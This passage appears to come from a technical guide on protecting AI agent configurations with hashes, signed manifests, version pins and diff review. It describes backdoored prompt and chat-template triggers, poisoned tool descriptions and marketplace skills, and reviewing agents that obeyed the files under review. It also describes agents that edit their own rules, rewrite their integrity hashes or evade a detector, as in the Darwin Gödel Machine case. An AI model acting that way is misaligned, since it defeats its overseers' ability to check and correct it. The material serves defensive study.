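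Changes were also concentrated in a small number of servers. Three-quarters of those that Bharti observed for long enough never changed their entry, and the most active 5% produced 61% of all changes. The daily rate therefore gives a misleading picture of how many servers change over a longer period. About 1.47% of entries changed on a typical day. If every entry had the same chance of changing each day, 35.8% would have changed after 30 days (1 − 0.98535³⁰), three times the actual share.

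Checking only the servers that changed most in the past doesn't work well. The top 5% of servers in Bharti's ranking by past changes included only about a fifth of the known servers whose descriptions changed next, and the ranking could not include servers that were added later.

Kraishan classifies a change as silent when a server's identifiers stay the same but its meaning or destination changes. By that definition, 40.6% of the servers with several versions changed silently. Most of these servers are counted because their descriptions were edited, and even a corrected typo counts as an edit. The 370 servers that moved to another host are more concerning, because the protocol does not notify existing users that their requests now go to a different machine.

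Neither study measured changes in the text that reaches the model. In both, the "description" is a catalogue entry that the registry limits to 100 characters. None of the 72,606 version records contains the descriptions of individual tools, because the registry does not store them. A server's operator could rewrite every tool's description, and the server would still be counted among the three-quarters that never changed.

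### Telling maintenance from attack

Nearly all of these changes could be ordinary maintenance. Companies change hosting providers, developers add features, and new projects often revise their descriptions. Kraishan expects that most of the 370 moves were routine, but nobody can confirm this from the registry because a planned migration and a takeover look the same there.

Kraishan also searched the source code of 14,353 servers for tool descriptions containing hidden instructions to the model and found none. If the search caught every case, the true share of servers with them would very likely be below 0.03%. But the scanner recognised only fairly obvious wording, and a running server can send text that isn't in its public code. The result is therefore good evidence that crude attacks are rare in this registry, but much weaker evidence that careful ones are.

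Servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a serious security warning, such as a network service open to anyone without a login. The changes were not necessarily hostile. Kraishan attributes the link to careless projects, which tend both to change their entries without notice and to leave security gaps. A silent change is still a reason to look at the server more closely.

A server that disappears and returns under the same name could also have a new owner. Bharti counted 778 such returns, only 12 of them with a different description. Each registry name is tied to a GitHub account or a verified web domain, so an impostor would need to control that account or domain. The data do not record ownership, so it is unknown whether any of the 12 had a new owner.

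An operator who finds a changed description or address therefore needs evidence from elsewhere, such as the publisher's release notes, the history of its source code or a reply from its maintainers. An honest change still needs approval from someone responsible for the agent, although asking for approval of every small edit has drawbacks. Even if the lag tool's publisher confirmed that it wrote the new tip and meant no harm, the database administrator would still have to reject the tip because it conflicts with rule 11.

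## Fixing a baseline with hashes and version pins

Whoever approves a version of an agent can record a hash of each file in it, and the harness can then check the files against those hashes every time the agent starts. A second copy of every file would also work, but a list of hashes is short enough to sign, send and keep well away from the agent. The check shows only that something has changed, so a person still has to find out what changed and decide whether to accept it.

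### From a folder to a signed baseline

1. List every file and setting that the baseline covers, including tool definitions that arrive from outside servers.
2. Convert each one to a standard form, so that the same content always produces the same bytes.
3. Compute a hash of each with SHA-256, a widely used standard algorithm.
4. Write the names and hashes into a single list, the manifest.
5. Hash the manifest, and have the person who approved the version sign that hash.
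6. Store the manifest and signature where the agent cannot write.
7. Recompute every hash each time the agent loads its files and each time it creates a child, and stop if any hash differs.

The most important choice is what to hash or pin, because the check can't detect changes to anything else. Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger Judges Do Not See More*, built a test agent whose manifest listed six components: the model, system prompt, tools, document search, software packages and the code that edits the model's output. They then changed things the manifest did not list, and every recorded hash still matched. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 changed 33.3% of 120 outputs. Inserting an instruction through the chat template, which joins separate messages into the text the model reads, changed 77.5%.

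The standard form is necessary because two files can look identical on screen and contain different bytes. Windows programs often end each line with two characters where Linux programs use one, and some editors leave spaces at the ends of lines. In *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, Madatha (2026) removes such differences by using one kind of line ending, deleting trailing spaces, turning leading tabs into spaces and collapsing blank lines. Code blocks stay unchanged because spacing can change what code does.

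Settings and tool definitions often use JSON, a format of named values in which the order of the names has no meaning. *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)* (Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman) defines a standard form that sorts the names, removes spacing between elements, writes each number in one way (4.50 becomes 4.5) and encodes the result as UTF-8. It keeps the order of lists, as a playbook requires, because swapping rules 8 and 9 would change the procedure. It doesn't convert the two encodings of "é" (one character, or "e" plus an accent) to a single form, so two files that look the same can still have different hashes.

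The harness should put the standard form of the file into the prompt. If it hashes a cleaned-up copy but loads the original, the model receives unchecked text. If the harness truncates long files, as OpenClaw does, a file can also pass the check while its last rules never reach the model. Hashing the fixed part of the assembled prompt as well would reveal the truncation.

A manifest can't contain its own hash, because adding the hash to the file would change the hash. The data release for *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) therefore has a manifest that covers every included file except itself, plus a separate hash of the whole package.

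A signature shows who approved a version, which a hash alone cannot do. The approver signs with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but not produce one. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) similarly holds that hashes can prove that a record existed and has not changed, while other controls must establish who made it and with what authority. The signature therefore distinguishes a baseline from any other version.

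### What a hash guarantees

SHA-256 turns a file of almost any length into a 256-bit value, usually displayed as 64 letters and digits. According to NIST's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2015), nobody can feasibly construct a file that matches a given hash, or find two different files with the same hash. An accidental edit has about one chance in 2²⁵⁶, a number with 78 digits, of leaving the hash unchanged.

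The algorithm splits the file into 512-bit blocks and starts with a fixed 256-bit value. It mixes the first block into that value through many rounds of adding, shifting and rotating bits, then uses the result as the starting value for the next block. Suppose the agent changes "30 seconds" in rule 11 to "60 seconds". In the usual encoding, the characters "3" and "6" differ in only two bits, but each addition and rotation spreads that difference to more bits, and every later block mixes it further. By the end, about half of the 256 bits have changed, as they would for an unrelated file. Comparing two hashes therefore doesn't show how large an edit was. Measuring that takes a different kind of fingerprint.

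Hashes can reveal edits that testing misses. Su and colleagues added a harmful instruction to a system prompt that took effect only when a trigger appeared in the user's message. On the ordinary tests, the altered agent always made the same decisions as the original. On 58 requests containing the trigger, 81.0% of its outputs were harmful. The altered prompt had a different hash, so the manifest check detected the edit at once.

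Su and colleagues also prove a limit on testing. Let ε be the average difference between two versions' output probabilities on the test inputs, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). A test with N samples can then do better than guessing by at most

$$N\varepsilon$$

If ε is zero, no number of tests will distinguish the two versions. A hash check can still distinguish them, but only if it covers the component that changed. When the researchers put a triggered instruction into the chat template instead, which was not on the list of hashed components, 86.2% of the triggered outputs were harmful, and the agent passed both the tests and the hash check.

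### The database playbook as a baseline

Suppose the database administrator approves the twelve rules on 1 March, and the baseline has four entries. The letters below stand for 64-character hashes.

| Entry | Contents | Recorded hash |
|---|---|---|
| playbook.md | The twelve rules | A |
| prompt.md | The system prompt | B |
| tools.json | Tool names, descriptions and input formats, as the servers sent them | C |
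| settings.json | Model name, temperature, chat template, permissions, package versions | D |

A program hashes this list to get M, and the administrator signs M. The list and the signature go to a server that the agent can read from but not write to.

At the next start, the harness hashes the list again and uses the administrator's public key to check the signature on M. It then recomputes A to D from the current files. If the agent has raised the limit in rule 11 to 60 seconds, the playbook hashes to A′ instead of A and the harness refuses to load it. If the lag tool's supplier has added its tip about restarting the primary, tools.json hashes to C′. The harness can tell which file changed, but it would need a separate hash for each rule to tell which rule changed. A deleted rule 11 would then show up as a missing entry.

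If the administrator later approves the 60-second limit, they sign a new manifest containing A′, and the harness accepts the file it had rejected.

The harness must also reject files that are not on the list. Otherwise the agent could leave playbook.md alone and add a second file with contrary advice, and all four hashes would still match.

### Checking one file among 1,024

With a library of 1,024 skills, checking one skill against a signed list requires the whole list. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, avoids this. A program hashes every file, groups the hashes in pairs, and hashes each pair:

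$$\text{parent} = H(\text{left} \,\|\, \text{right})$$

Here H is SHA-256 and ∥ means joining two values end to end. Each round halves the number of hashes, so after ten rounds the 1,024 hashes (2¹⁰) are reduced to one, called the root. The administrator signs only the root.

To check one skill, a child agent's harness hashes the file and combines the result with the neighbouring hash, then repeats the combining step at each level until it reaches the top. If the file is the approved one, the final hash matches the signed root. The harness needs the file, its position and ten other hashes, which take up 320 bytes, compared with about 32,000 for the full list.

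Certificate Transparency, a public log of website certificates, uses such a tree. Most inherited configurations are small enough for a plain list. A tree is more useful when the library or log is very large, or when a child loads only a few skills at a time. Checking one skill this way doesn't show whether the other 1,023 files on the disk are intact.

### Three designs from 2026

In *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, Zhou (2026) puts a manifest hash into a digital certificate that the agent must present before it can use a protected resource. In *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, Metere (2026) signs each skill and forbids the agent from editing it during a session. Madatha adapts the lockfile for agents. In software projects, a lockfile records the exact version of every package the project uses.

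| Design | What it binds | What it leaves out | What the author tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou: certificates | The model's name and version; each tool's identifier, version, code hash and permissions | Memories, preferences and conversation; the code of closed tools | Seven attacks on a working group of agents, all detected; no false alarms in 90 clean runs |
| Metere: signed skills | Each skill's text and manifest, including the actions it may take | The model, memory, and prompts outside skills | An audit check in 27,000 simulated runs, but not the ban on edits |
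| Madatha: lockfile | Agent definitions, skills and other files installed from a central registry | Anything the project did not install from the registry | Ten altered files, all rejected at installation |

Zhou's manifest hash is

$$H^{cert} = \text{SHA-256}\big(\text{canonical}(\{(sid_i, ver_i, h_i, P_i)\}_{i=1}^{n})\big)$$

The certificate contains a hash of the agent's n tools. Each tool is described by its identifier (sid), its version (ver), a hash of its code (h) and its permissions (P), and the whole set is converted to a standard, or "canonical", form before it is hashed. When the agent requests access, a verifier recomputes the hash from the agent's current tools and refuses if the result differs from the one in the certificate. Computing the hash for 100 tools took 52 microseconds.

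The formula doesn't include a playbook unless someone packages it as a skill, so Rule 11 could disappear and the certificate would remain valid. Zhou deliberately leaves out changing context because every new message would otherwise invalidate the certificate, but an inherited playbook changes rarely enough to be worth including.

Only two of Zhou's seven attacks altered the tool list, one by adding a tool and one by replacing a tool's code. In another attack, the agent had the right certificate, tools and declared model, but secretly returned text that an attacker had written. The agent passed the certificate check, and Zhou caught the attack only by running the declared model again on the recorded input and comparing the answers.

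Metere's design comes closest to protecting a playbook while an agent is working. The harness verifies every skill before reading any outside input, then freezes the set. Any edit the agent attempts needs approval, and the log records the file's hash before and after the attempt, whether or not the edit is approved. An approved edit creates a new skill that needs verification before the next session. Each manifest has a version number that can only rise, so nobody can quietly reload an older signed skill with a known flaw.

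Metere's 27,000 runs tested whether the log of approved actions matched the actual changes to a set of files. The check caught every fault he introduced and raised no false alarms. But it compares only the action and the file, not the words written, so an agent with permission to correct a typo in the playbook could delete rule 11 instead and pass. Comparing the logged hash with a hash of the approved wording would catch the deletion.

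Madatha's installer hashes each file it fetches and stops if the result differs from the recorded value. It rejected ten files, which, as Madatha admits, confirms only that a hash check detects a changed hash. The same paper's survey of 10,008 public code repositories gives a better reason to adopt such a system. Of the 6,145 agent configuration files in those repositories, 58% had never been revised after being added, partly because half the files were no more than about four months old.

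The survey's main finding is that 10.1% of configuration files were exact copies of files in other, independent repositories. Madatha concludes from this that agent configurations circulate without any record of their origin. The evidence is weaker than it appears because four-fifths of the files counted (24,436) automate software builds and tests. The share of copies among the agent files alone could be much higher or much lower.

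### How integrity checks fail

A matching hash shows that the bytes are the same as the ones somebody recorded, but not whether they are good or how the agent will act. Even that guarantee holds only if the agent can't tamper with the record or the program that checks it.

If the manifest is in the agent's own folder, an agent that edits the playbook can also replace the hash. It may do this without hostile intent, for example when a user asks a coding agent to fix a failed integrity check and it runs the command that updates the hashes. Protecting the manifest is useless if the agent can edit the checking program. One version of the Darwin Gödel Machine defeated a detector in a similar way, by no longer recording the markers the detector relied on. The manifest, the public key and the checking program should all belong to a user account that the agent can't control.

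Madatha stamps the lockfile with an HMAC, a kind of hash that mixes in a secret key. The same key creates and checks the stamp, so anyone who can check it can also forge it. By default the software derives the key from the lockfile's location, and any program running as the same user, including the agent, can read it. Madatha offers the stamp as protection against accidents, such as a botched merge of two versions, and recommends a proper signing key for stronger protection. A public-key signature avoids the problem, provided the agent can't replace the public key with its own.

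Madatha's audit log has a similar weakness. The paper calls the log hash-chained but describes each line as carrying only a hash of its own content. Someone could delete a whole line, or edit one and recompute its hash, and the published checking procedure would not detect the change. Metere instead requires every record to include the hash of the record before it. Removing a line from the middle then breaks the chain, although someone could still cut off the latest lines undetected unless the operator stores the newest hash elsewhere.

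Memory is the largest gap in what most of these systems hash, but *Episodic-to-Semantic Consolidation Without Identity Drift* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) presents leaving it out as an advantage. The paper's program turns a robot's event log into facts, such as the right grip strength for a glass cup, and stores them outside the hashed manifest. In simulations of 1,000 decisions, the facts reduced unproductive attempts by 79.8% compared with a calibrated baseline, and the manifest's hash never changed. The title is accurate about the hash, but the agent was making very different decisions. The check would also miss a harmful lesson, such as the database agent's "Restart the primary to clear replication lag".

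The design calculates each fact from the log with a fixed rule, so an auditor can rerun the calculation and get exactly the same bytes. This works for counts and averages, but not for lessons written by a language model, which may word them differently each time.

By contrast, *AgentDID* (2026) hashes an agent's complete context. Two parties to a conversation each hash their own record and compare the hashes to check whether either record is missing something. Because the hash changes with every message, nobody can approve it in advance. The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes a more practical option, in which each memory entry is signed separately, together with its source's hash, the time and the author. Unsigned or altered entries are discarded when the harness retrieves them. The store can then grow while each approved entry stays fixed.

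Signing entries separately has two limits. If the agent holds the signing key, it can sign a bad lesson as easily as a good one. And if someone deletes an entry, the remaining signatures are all still valid. The survey's method for logging an agent's actions would expose the deletion, if applied to memory:

$$\text{Root}_t = H(\text{Root}_{t-1} \,\|\, H(\text{entry}_t))$$

Each new root depends on all the entries before it, so a store with one missing no longer leads to the recorded root.

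Harmless edits also raise alarms. Su and colleagues reworded a system prompt without changing its meaning and, separately, installed a minor package update. The hash check failed both times, even though the agent made the same decisions in all 120 tasks. Converting text to a standard form before hashing can prevent alarms from changed line endings, but not from changed words. If most alarms are harmless, reviewers may start approving changes without reading them, so it helps to collect minor edits and review them together.

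Finally, hashes preserve whatever is in the baseline, including its faults. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu et al., 2026) describes a campaign in February 2026 that compromised at least 1,184 skills in one large marketplace to steal passwords and other credentials. The major marketplaces require no security review before publication, and a user's single approval of a skill remains in force. If a company had put one of those skills in its baseline, every child would have inherited an exact copy, and every check would have passed. A signature wouldn't have helped, because it shows that somebody endorsed the skill, not that the skill is safe. Similarly, if the administrator signs the database playbook after rule 11 has been lost, the harness will reject any attempt to restore the rule until someone signs the playbook again.

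### Pinning packages, tools and models

Hashing works on files that the operator holds. Packages, tools and models often come from someone else, and the configuration refers to them by name. A version pin specifies one exact version and excludes all others, so "latest" and "2.0 or later" are not pins.

Zhou suggests allowing version ranges such as "web_search@^2.0", which conventionally accepts every release from 2.0 up to but not including 3.0, so that a tool update doesn't always require a new certificate. This gives up part of the protection and saves very little computing. Zhou estimates that an agent with ten tools that update weekly needs about 520 certificate operations a year, each taking less than a ten-thousandth of a second. Most of the time goes to having someone review the updates, and a range skips that review.

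A software package's version number is only a label that the publisher chose. A lockfile can record a hash beside the number for each package an agent uses and for that package's dependencies. If someone publishes different code under the same number, the hashes won't match and the installation fails. Pins keep old security flaws in place, so the operator needs to consider updates on a regular schedule.

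A tool on another company's server is harder to pin because the harness can't hash the code that runs there. It can hash the tool's description and input format before they reach the model, both each time it connects and whenever the server announces a change. Zhou's manifest has the same limit, since it covers only the public description of a closed tool. The supplier of the lag tool could start reporting milliseconds instead of seconds without changing the description. Running a pinned copy of the tool on the company's own machines avoids this, if the supplier allows it.

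An operator can download an open model's weights and hash them like any other file. If the model runs on a provider's servers, the operator can pin it only by name and usually gets no hash of the weights to verify. Providers commonly offer a general name, which they redirect to newer releases, and a dated name that refers to one release. With a dated name, the provider normally promises not to substitute a newer release, but it may still withdraw the release or change the software and filters around the model. The same question may also get different answers.

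Zhou sent the same 100 prompts repeatedly to nine models at temperature zero to measure how much answers vary under a fixed model name. The score was the share of character positions at which two answers matched. For answers from the same model, it ranged from 0.987 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.169 for Kimi K2.5, while answers from different models averaged 0.114. One extra word near the start of an answer can lower the score sharply because it shifts every character after it. Some of the variation may also come from OpenRouter, the intermediary that handled the prompts, which can send requests for the same model to different hosts. For most of these models, a changed answer is therefore weak evidence that the provider has changed the model.

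An operator can also try to identify a model by its answers to chosen questions. With 40 such questions, Su and colleagues picked the right model out of three 76.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Two models from the same family, one more than four times the size of the other, gave identical answers to 37.5% of the questions. Special hardware can certify which program produced an answer, but Zhou notes that most commercial model services do not offer it.

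## Reviewing and approving differences

When the harness refuses to load a file because its hash no longer matches the baseline, someone has to find out what changed and decide whether to accept it. Suppose the database agent's playbook fails the check one Monday. The administrator then needs to:

1. display a diff between the approved text and the new text;
2. identify which part changed, and which person or program changed it;
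3. get a reason for the change;
4. judge how it will affect the agent's behaviour;
5. approve or reject it;
6. record the decision and the reason, with the hash of the exact text.

Here the diff shows that the limit in rule 11 rose from 30 seconds to 60, and the log shows that the agent made the edit on Saturday after a single lucky restart. This edit is easier to judge than most real changes, and the administrator rejects it and restores the approved file.

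### From a diff to a decision

Many companies assemble prompts from shared pieces and settings, so a diff of the source files can miss a change in what the model reads. Mahesh (2026), in *Building scalable AI agents with modular prompt transpilation*, a post on Google's developer blog, gives an example in which one setting controls whether the prompt lets an agent recommend repairs. Switching it changes the prompt but none of the prompt files. Mahesh recommends generating the complete prompt in advance and storing it, so that reviewers can compare finished texts. An automatic check then regenerates the prompt and stops the release if it differs from the stored copy.

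The Amazon Web Services guide *AGENTOPS02-BP02 Implement configuration drift detection and remediation* recommends logging who made each change and requiring a written justification and sign-off, but it offers no data on whether this prevents drift. Developers have often left out the reason for a change. In *Prompting in the Wild*, Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues (2024) examined 931 commit messages, the notes developers attach to saved changes, from commits that had altered a prompt. Only 204 mentioned the prompt, and 142 of those were as vague as "Tweak prompts". The other 62, or 7% of the 931, contained specific information about the prompt change.

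Some systems also require a prediction with each edit. In *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), the agent that edits a harness lists the failures it expects each edit to fix and the tasks on which the edit might hurt performance. After the next round of tests, software rolls back edits whose predicted fixes did not appear. Such a prediction is easier to check than a stated aim like "improve clarity", but it won't reveal that an edit removed a rule if no test depends on that rule.

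A reviewer judging the effect of a revision should look first for added, deleted or altered rules. In Wang and colleagues' tests of skill revisions, revising only prose or examples changed compliance with the existing rules by less than two percentage points, while deleting a rule lowered compliance with it by 27 to 33 points. Compliance fell by only 12 points when a rule was deleted as a duplicate, but by 58 when it was deleted because the maintainer had replaced it.

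A prompt line that seems to concern only style can affect the quality of an agent's work. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an instruction that limited the coding agent to 25 words between tool calls and about 100 in a final answer. The instruction passed several weeks of internal testing. After users complained about quality, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop caused by this instruction. They withdrew it four days after its release.

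A changed line can also contradict one that stayed the same. In one prompt change studied by Tafreshipour and colleagues, a developer told a model to write code in chunks of 150 lines instead of 400, but the end of the prompt still asked for the next 400. The researchers confirmed 15 such inconsistencies among 1,262 prompt changes, though a model did the initial screening and may have missed some. Reviewers therefore need to read the whole file, not just the highlighted lines.

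Approval must apply to the text the reviewer read. Ouroboros, a self-modifying coding agent, takes a fingerprint of the diff before and after review and cancels the change if the fingerprints differ. Without that check, an agent could revise its edit while the reviewer was reading the earlier version.

### Why the first approved version still matters

Suppose ten edits each replace a random 5% of a playbook's text. Each edit leaves 95% of whatever original text remained, so the expected share left at the end is

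$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

Suppose an agent edits a playbook ten times, replacing a random 5% of the text each time. A reviewer who compares each version with its parent never sees more than a 5% change, but comparing the latest version with the first shows that about 40% of the text is new. After 20 such edits, only 36% of the original would remain, and after 50, only 8%. Real edits aren't random, so these figures illustrate the problem rather than predict its size. After ten edits, 95% of the original could survive if the agent kept rewriting the same paragraph, but only half would if it never changed the same passage twice.

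Small edits also need review. Deleting rule 11 from the 123-word database playbook removes ten words, or 8%, while changing the rule's limit from 30 to 60 alters one word, or less than 1%. A team that automatically accepted edits to less than 5% of the words would accept the new limit.

The software engineer Arpit Bhayani advises developers to diff every edit against the original specification as well as the previous version. Comparing with the previous version is still useful because it shows one change at a time, while its author can still explain it. AWS recommends comparing the configurations in development, testing and live use on a schedule, with an alert for any difference that no approved change explains. This would catch a manual tweak that somebody forgot to undo, but not a prohibition weakened through three approved edits, because every difference would have an approval on file.

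To catch that kind of loss, the administrator can go through the twelve original rules and find either each rule's present wording or the decision that removed it. The reference copy for this comparison should change only when someone has reviewed the total difference and approved the new version as a whole, unlike the signed manifest, which changes with every approved edit. If the reference copy were updated after every small approval, it would be the same as the parent.

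### Fingerprints that survive rewording

These comparisons assume the reviewer knows which approved version a file came from. That may be unclear if an agent has renamed and reworded a skill, or if a copy has been re-imported from a marketplace. *Per-Component Skill Identity* (Liu, Wu and Li, 2026) proposes replacing the SHA-256 hash, which matches only an unchanged file, with a fingerprint that is similar for similar texts.

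Their program separates a skill into its prompt, code and tool declarations. For each part, a language-processing model produces an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that represents the meaning of the text as a direction in space. The program then tests this direction against 320 randomly placed planes, which are the same for everybody, and writes 1 or 0 depending on which side of each plane it falls. Texts with similar meanings point in similar directions, so few planes separate them. The similarity of two parts is

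$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of differing bits}}{320}$$

If the angle between the two directions is θ, a random plane separates them with probability θ/π, so the expected similarity is 1 − θ/π. Directions at right angles would score 0.5, but unrelated skills typically score closer to 0.68 because most text and code share some vocabulary. Liu and colleagues use a weighted average of the three scores for the whole skill and count 0.85 or more as a near-copy. The three fingerprints together take up at most 120 bytes, however long the skill is.

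Scoring code and prompts separately helps show what changed. Two skills in the collection, one for analysing spreadsheet data and one for handling health measurements, had a code similarity of 1.000 but a prompt similarity of 0.772. Somebody had evidently reused the code for a new purpose, which a single overall score would have obscured.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on 906 skills: 502 harmless ones, 44 malicious ones found in public, and 360 that two attack programs had made by inserting harmful content into clean skills. The fingerprint matched 335 of the 360 generated skills (93%) to a harmless one. It also usually indicated which part of the skill the attack had mainly changed. One attack program mainly added a script, and the code score fell more than the prompt score in 159 of 184 pairs. The other mainly edited instructions, and the prompt score fell more in 41 of 51 pairs.

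Only 3 of the 44 malicious skills found in public resembled any of the harmless ones. The method can recognise a tampered copy only if the clean original is in the collection. For the generated skills, it nearly always was, because of how the attack programs made them. Real attackers may write malicious skills from scratch or copy skills that nobody has registered. The 93% therefore measures how well the fingerprint traces a modified copy of a known skill, and is only weak evidence of how many malicious skills it would find.

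A high similarity score doesn't show that an edit is harmless either. Liu and colleagues could pair 262 of the generated skills with their clean originals, and the prompts differed in 252 pairs. Every altered prompt still scored above 0.85, including those with a new line instructing the agent to run the harmful script. A change from "never" to "always" in rule 11 would probably score high too. Liu and colleagues advise reviewers to use a fuzzy match only to find the approved original, never to approve an edit, and then to use exact hashes to see which parts differ.

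### How carefully people and models review instructions

All of this depends on somebody reading the diff, and the best available evidence suggests that many people don't. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) examined 2,870 pull requests (proposed changes that other developers can discuss before accepting them) that changed files of instructions for agents. Only 792 (27.6%) received a comment that raised a concern about the instructions. In another 949, reviewers or automated tools commented only on other matters. More than two-thirds of the pull requests also changed other files, usually code, so reviewers had to divide their attention. And 72% of the instruction files were new, so there was no earlier version to compare them with.

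These figures partly overstate the neglect, because a reviewer who read the instructions carefully and found nothing wrong would not have raised a concern. But the sample favoured reviewed changes, since it included only pull requests that somebody other than the author had commented on, in projects with more than 100 GitHub stars (a measure of popularity). Edits that an agent saves directly to its own playbook probably get less attention.

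Yang and colleagues also gave 446 of the pull requests to three AI code reviewers, using models that newer ones have since overtaken. People had raised 1,912 valid concerns about these changes. Each AI reviewer caught between 1.3% and 3.9% of them, and the three together caught 6.9%. This shows that they couldn't replace human reviewers, although the test gave no credit for other valid problems they might have found. The largest group of human concerns, 648 in all, was about something missing, such as a rule or a prerequisite, and the best tool found 27 of them. In several cases, a reviewing agent had loaded the proposed file as its own instructions and followed it. A reviewing model should therefore receive such a file as quoted material and take its instructions from elsewhere.

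Newer models may be better at reviewing changes. When Anthropic reran its code reviewer on a bug that several human and automated reviews had missed, Claude Opus 4.7 found it and Opus 4.6 did not. However, that bug was in ordinary code rather than in a prompt or playbook.

In *Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026), a panel of models reviews the agent's changes to itself. The longest-running agent made 1,522 reviewed attempts in 161 days, and the panel's recent rejection rate was 63.5%. Nobody counted how many rejected edits were harmless or how many accepted ones were harmful, so the rejection rate doesn't show how accurate the panel is. Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge that the panel may share the agent's blind spots.

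### The cost of asking about every change

The number of approval requests people get depends on which changes trigger them. In *SchemaCaps*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) calculated how many requests different rules would have produced for tools from 39 public MCP server packages. They compared successive releases from a sample of 604 published over 21 months.

| When the user must approve a tool again | Requests | What passes without a request |
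|---|---|---|
| Any part of its definition changes | 2,004 | Nothing visible in the definition |
| Its input format changes | 1,197 | New titles and descriptions |
| A call that used to work might now fail | 617 | 412 format changes that let the agent send something new |
| The tool might accept something new (SchemaCaps) | 645 | New descriptions, and formats that only became stricter |

The strictest rule produced 2,004 requests, of which 807 concerned only a description or title. Third-party packages accounted for 1,895 of the 2,004, so choosing suppliers that rarely change their tools would avoid much of the review work.

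The third rule is a common test of whether a software update is safe, but it ensures only that old calls keep working and doesn't protect the user. In one release, the tool Desktop Commander accepted a command and a time limit. The next release also let the agent choose the shell, the program that interprets the command. All the old calls still worked, but the same command can do something different in another shell, so the user's earlier approval no longer covered everything the agent could do.

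SchemaCaps compares the values that each input could take before and after the update. If $V_a$ is the set of values the old format allowed for input $a$, and $V'_a$ is the set the new format allows, the approval carries over only if

$$V'_a \subseteq V_a \quad \text{for every input } a$$

The new format may remove options but not add them. Adding an input counts as adding options, and so does making a required input optional, because the server then chooses a value whenever the agent leaves it out. If the program can't determine whether a change adds options, it prompts the user. In a set of artificial tests, an earlier version of the rule wrongly allowed 27 of 330 changes that added options. After Ameur and colleagues corrected the rule, it allowed none.

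The main weakness of SchemaCaps for an inherited configuration is that it ignores descriptions, so it would let through the lag tool's new tip about restarting the primary. Adding a request for each of the 807 title and description changes would raise the total to about 1,450. The true figure would be somewhat higher, because some of the format changes that SchemaCaps lets through probably also came with new descriptions. No rule in the table detects a tool whose behavior changes while its definition stays the same.

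Existing software mostly doesn't request approval when a tool changes. Ameur and colleagues surveyed eight products and ran four of them against a server that changed a file-reading tool during a session. The tool lost a restriction on which files it could read and gained an option to send data to a web address, but kept its name and description. The official Python and TypeScript toolkits used the new version without requesting approval. Vercel's toolkit did the same by default, though it has an optional setting that reports any change. The scanner mcp-scan gave no warning because it hashed only the description. According to its source code, the editor VS Code keeps an approval as long as the tool's name stays the same, and Claude Code's documentation describes permission rules that match tool names. The researchers couldn't determine how Claude Desktop and Cursor handle such changes.

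### How much to freeze

Reviewers have limited time, and developers disagree about which changes need approval. One approach is to freeze a small core and let the agent edit the rest. Bhayani would freeze the goal and constraints and leave examples and phrasing open. The self-improving research agent described in *Infinity Machine* (2026) can edit its prompts, skills and playbook, but not anything that would let it change its own grade, such as the scoring programs and the record of versions. The database agent could edit rule 11 under this second division but not under Bhayani's.

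The best argument for a frozen core is that it protects the most important text without relying on anyone to notice a bad edit. Its main drawback is rigidity. If a faster network made 60 seconds a safe limit, the agent would have to keep using the old limit until a person intervened. Freezing a rule also doesn't prevent other text from overriding it. An agent that couldn't edit rule 11 could still add a line saying that the rule doesn't apply during maintenance.

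Others want a person to approve every change. Metere requires approval for any edit an agent attempts to make to a loaded skill. Mahesh would let an agent draft a new skill after solving an unfamiliar problem, but only as a pull request that a human reviews and merges. AWS wants companies to review prompt changes as they would code changes. At its best, human review catches unanticipated harmful edits before they take effect. Its main drawback is the time it takes reviewers. The pull requests studied by Yang and colleagues also suggest that reviewers often approve changes with little scrutiny of the instructions.

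Krentsel, Ratnasamy and colleagues (2026), in *Exo*, argue for letting an agent edit itself freely and auditing the edits later. Their agent can rewrite its prompts, tools and memory handling during a task. A small protected layer keeps a history that the agent can add to but not alter, and a separate program, the guardian, controls whether a new version may start. After practising on 50 AppWorld scenarios, the agent completed 96.9% of new tasks, the same share as an identical agent that couldn't edit itself, and its model costs were 61% lower. The agent learns quickly, and auditors can see every edit and the events that led to it.

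The main drawback of free editing is that harm can occur before the audit. By default, Exo's guardian checks only that the new code builds, so a version without rule 11 would start normally. An auditor could later find the edit and restore the rule, but that would not recover data lost in a restart. Krentsel and colleagues suggest that future guardians could test a revision or request a person's approval.

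They didn't test an agent that had to wait for approval, so their results don't show that approval would have cancelled the savings. In one run of several hours, the agent made 16 edits to itself, few enough for a person to read. Whether an edit can wait for a later audit depends mostly on what could go wrong in the meantime. If the database agent writes a wrong note about which disk fills up first, it may waste a few minutes, so a weekly audit is soon enough. A change to rule 11 needs approval before the agent can use it.

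## Keeping the sanity checks from one generation to the next

A diff shows a reviewer which words changed, but someone has to run a check to find out whether the change made the agent worse. Checks can also disappear between generations.

Some checks are part of the playbook, and the agent performs them as it works. Rule 12, the row-count comparison, is one of these, and it protects the data during a real incident. Other checks are tests outside the playbook that a person or program runs on the agent. To test whether the agent still follows rule 12, the database administrator could keep a damaged replica with a million rows missing, give it to every new version of the agent, and fail any version that declares it healthy.

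### How checks disappear

The examples in this table are invented.

| Loss | Rule 12 in the playbook | The damaged-replica test |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | A rewrite drops the rule | Somebody removes the test because it keeps failing |
| Weakened | "Compare row counts if time allows" | The test now tolerates a 5% difference in rows |
| Skipped | The rule is intact, but the agent ignores it | The release script runs the test only after code changes, not playbook edits |
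| Made trivial | The agent compares a replica's row count with itself | Somebody repairs the damaged replica, so every version passes |

Deleting or weakening a check leaves a trace in a diff. Skipping it may not, and a trivial check keeps producing passes.

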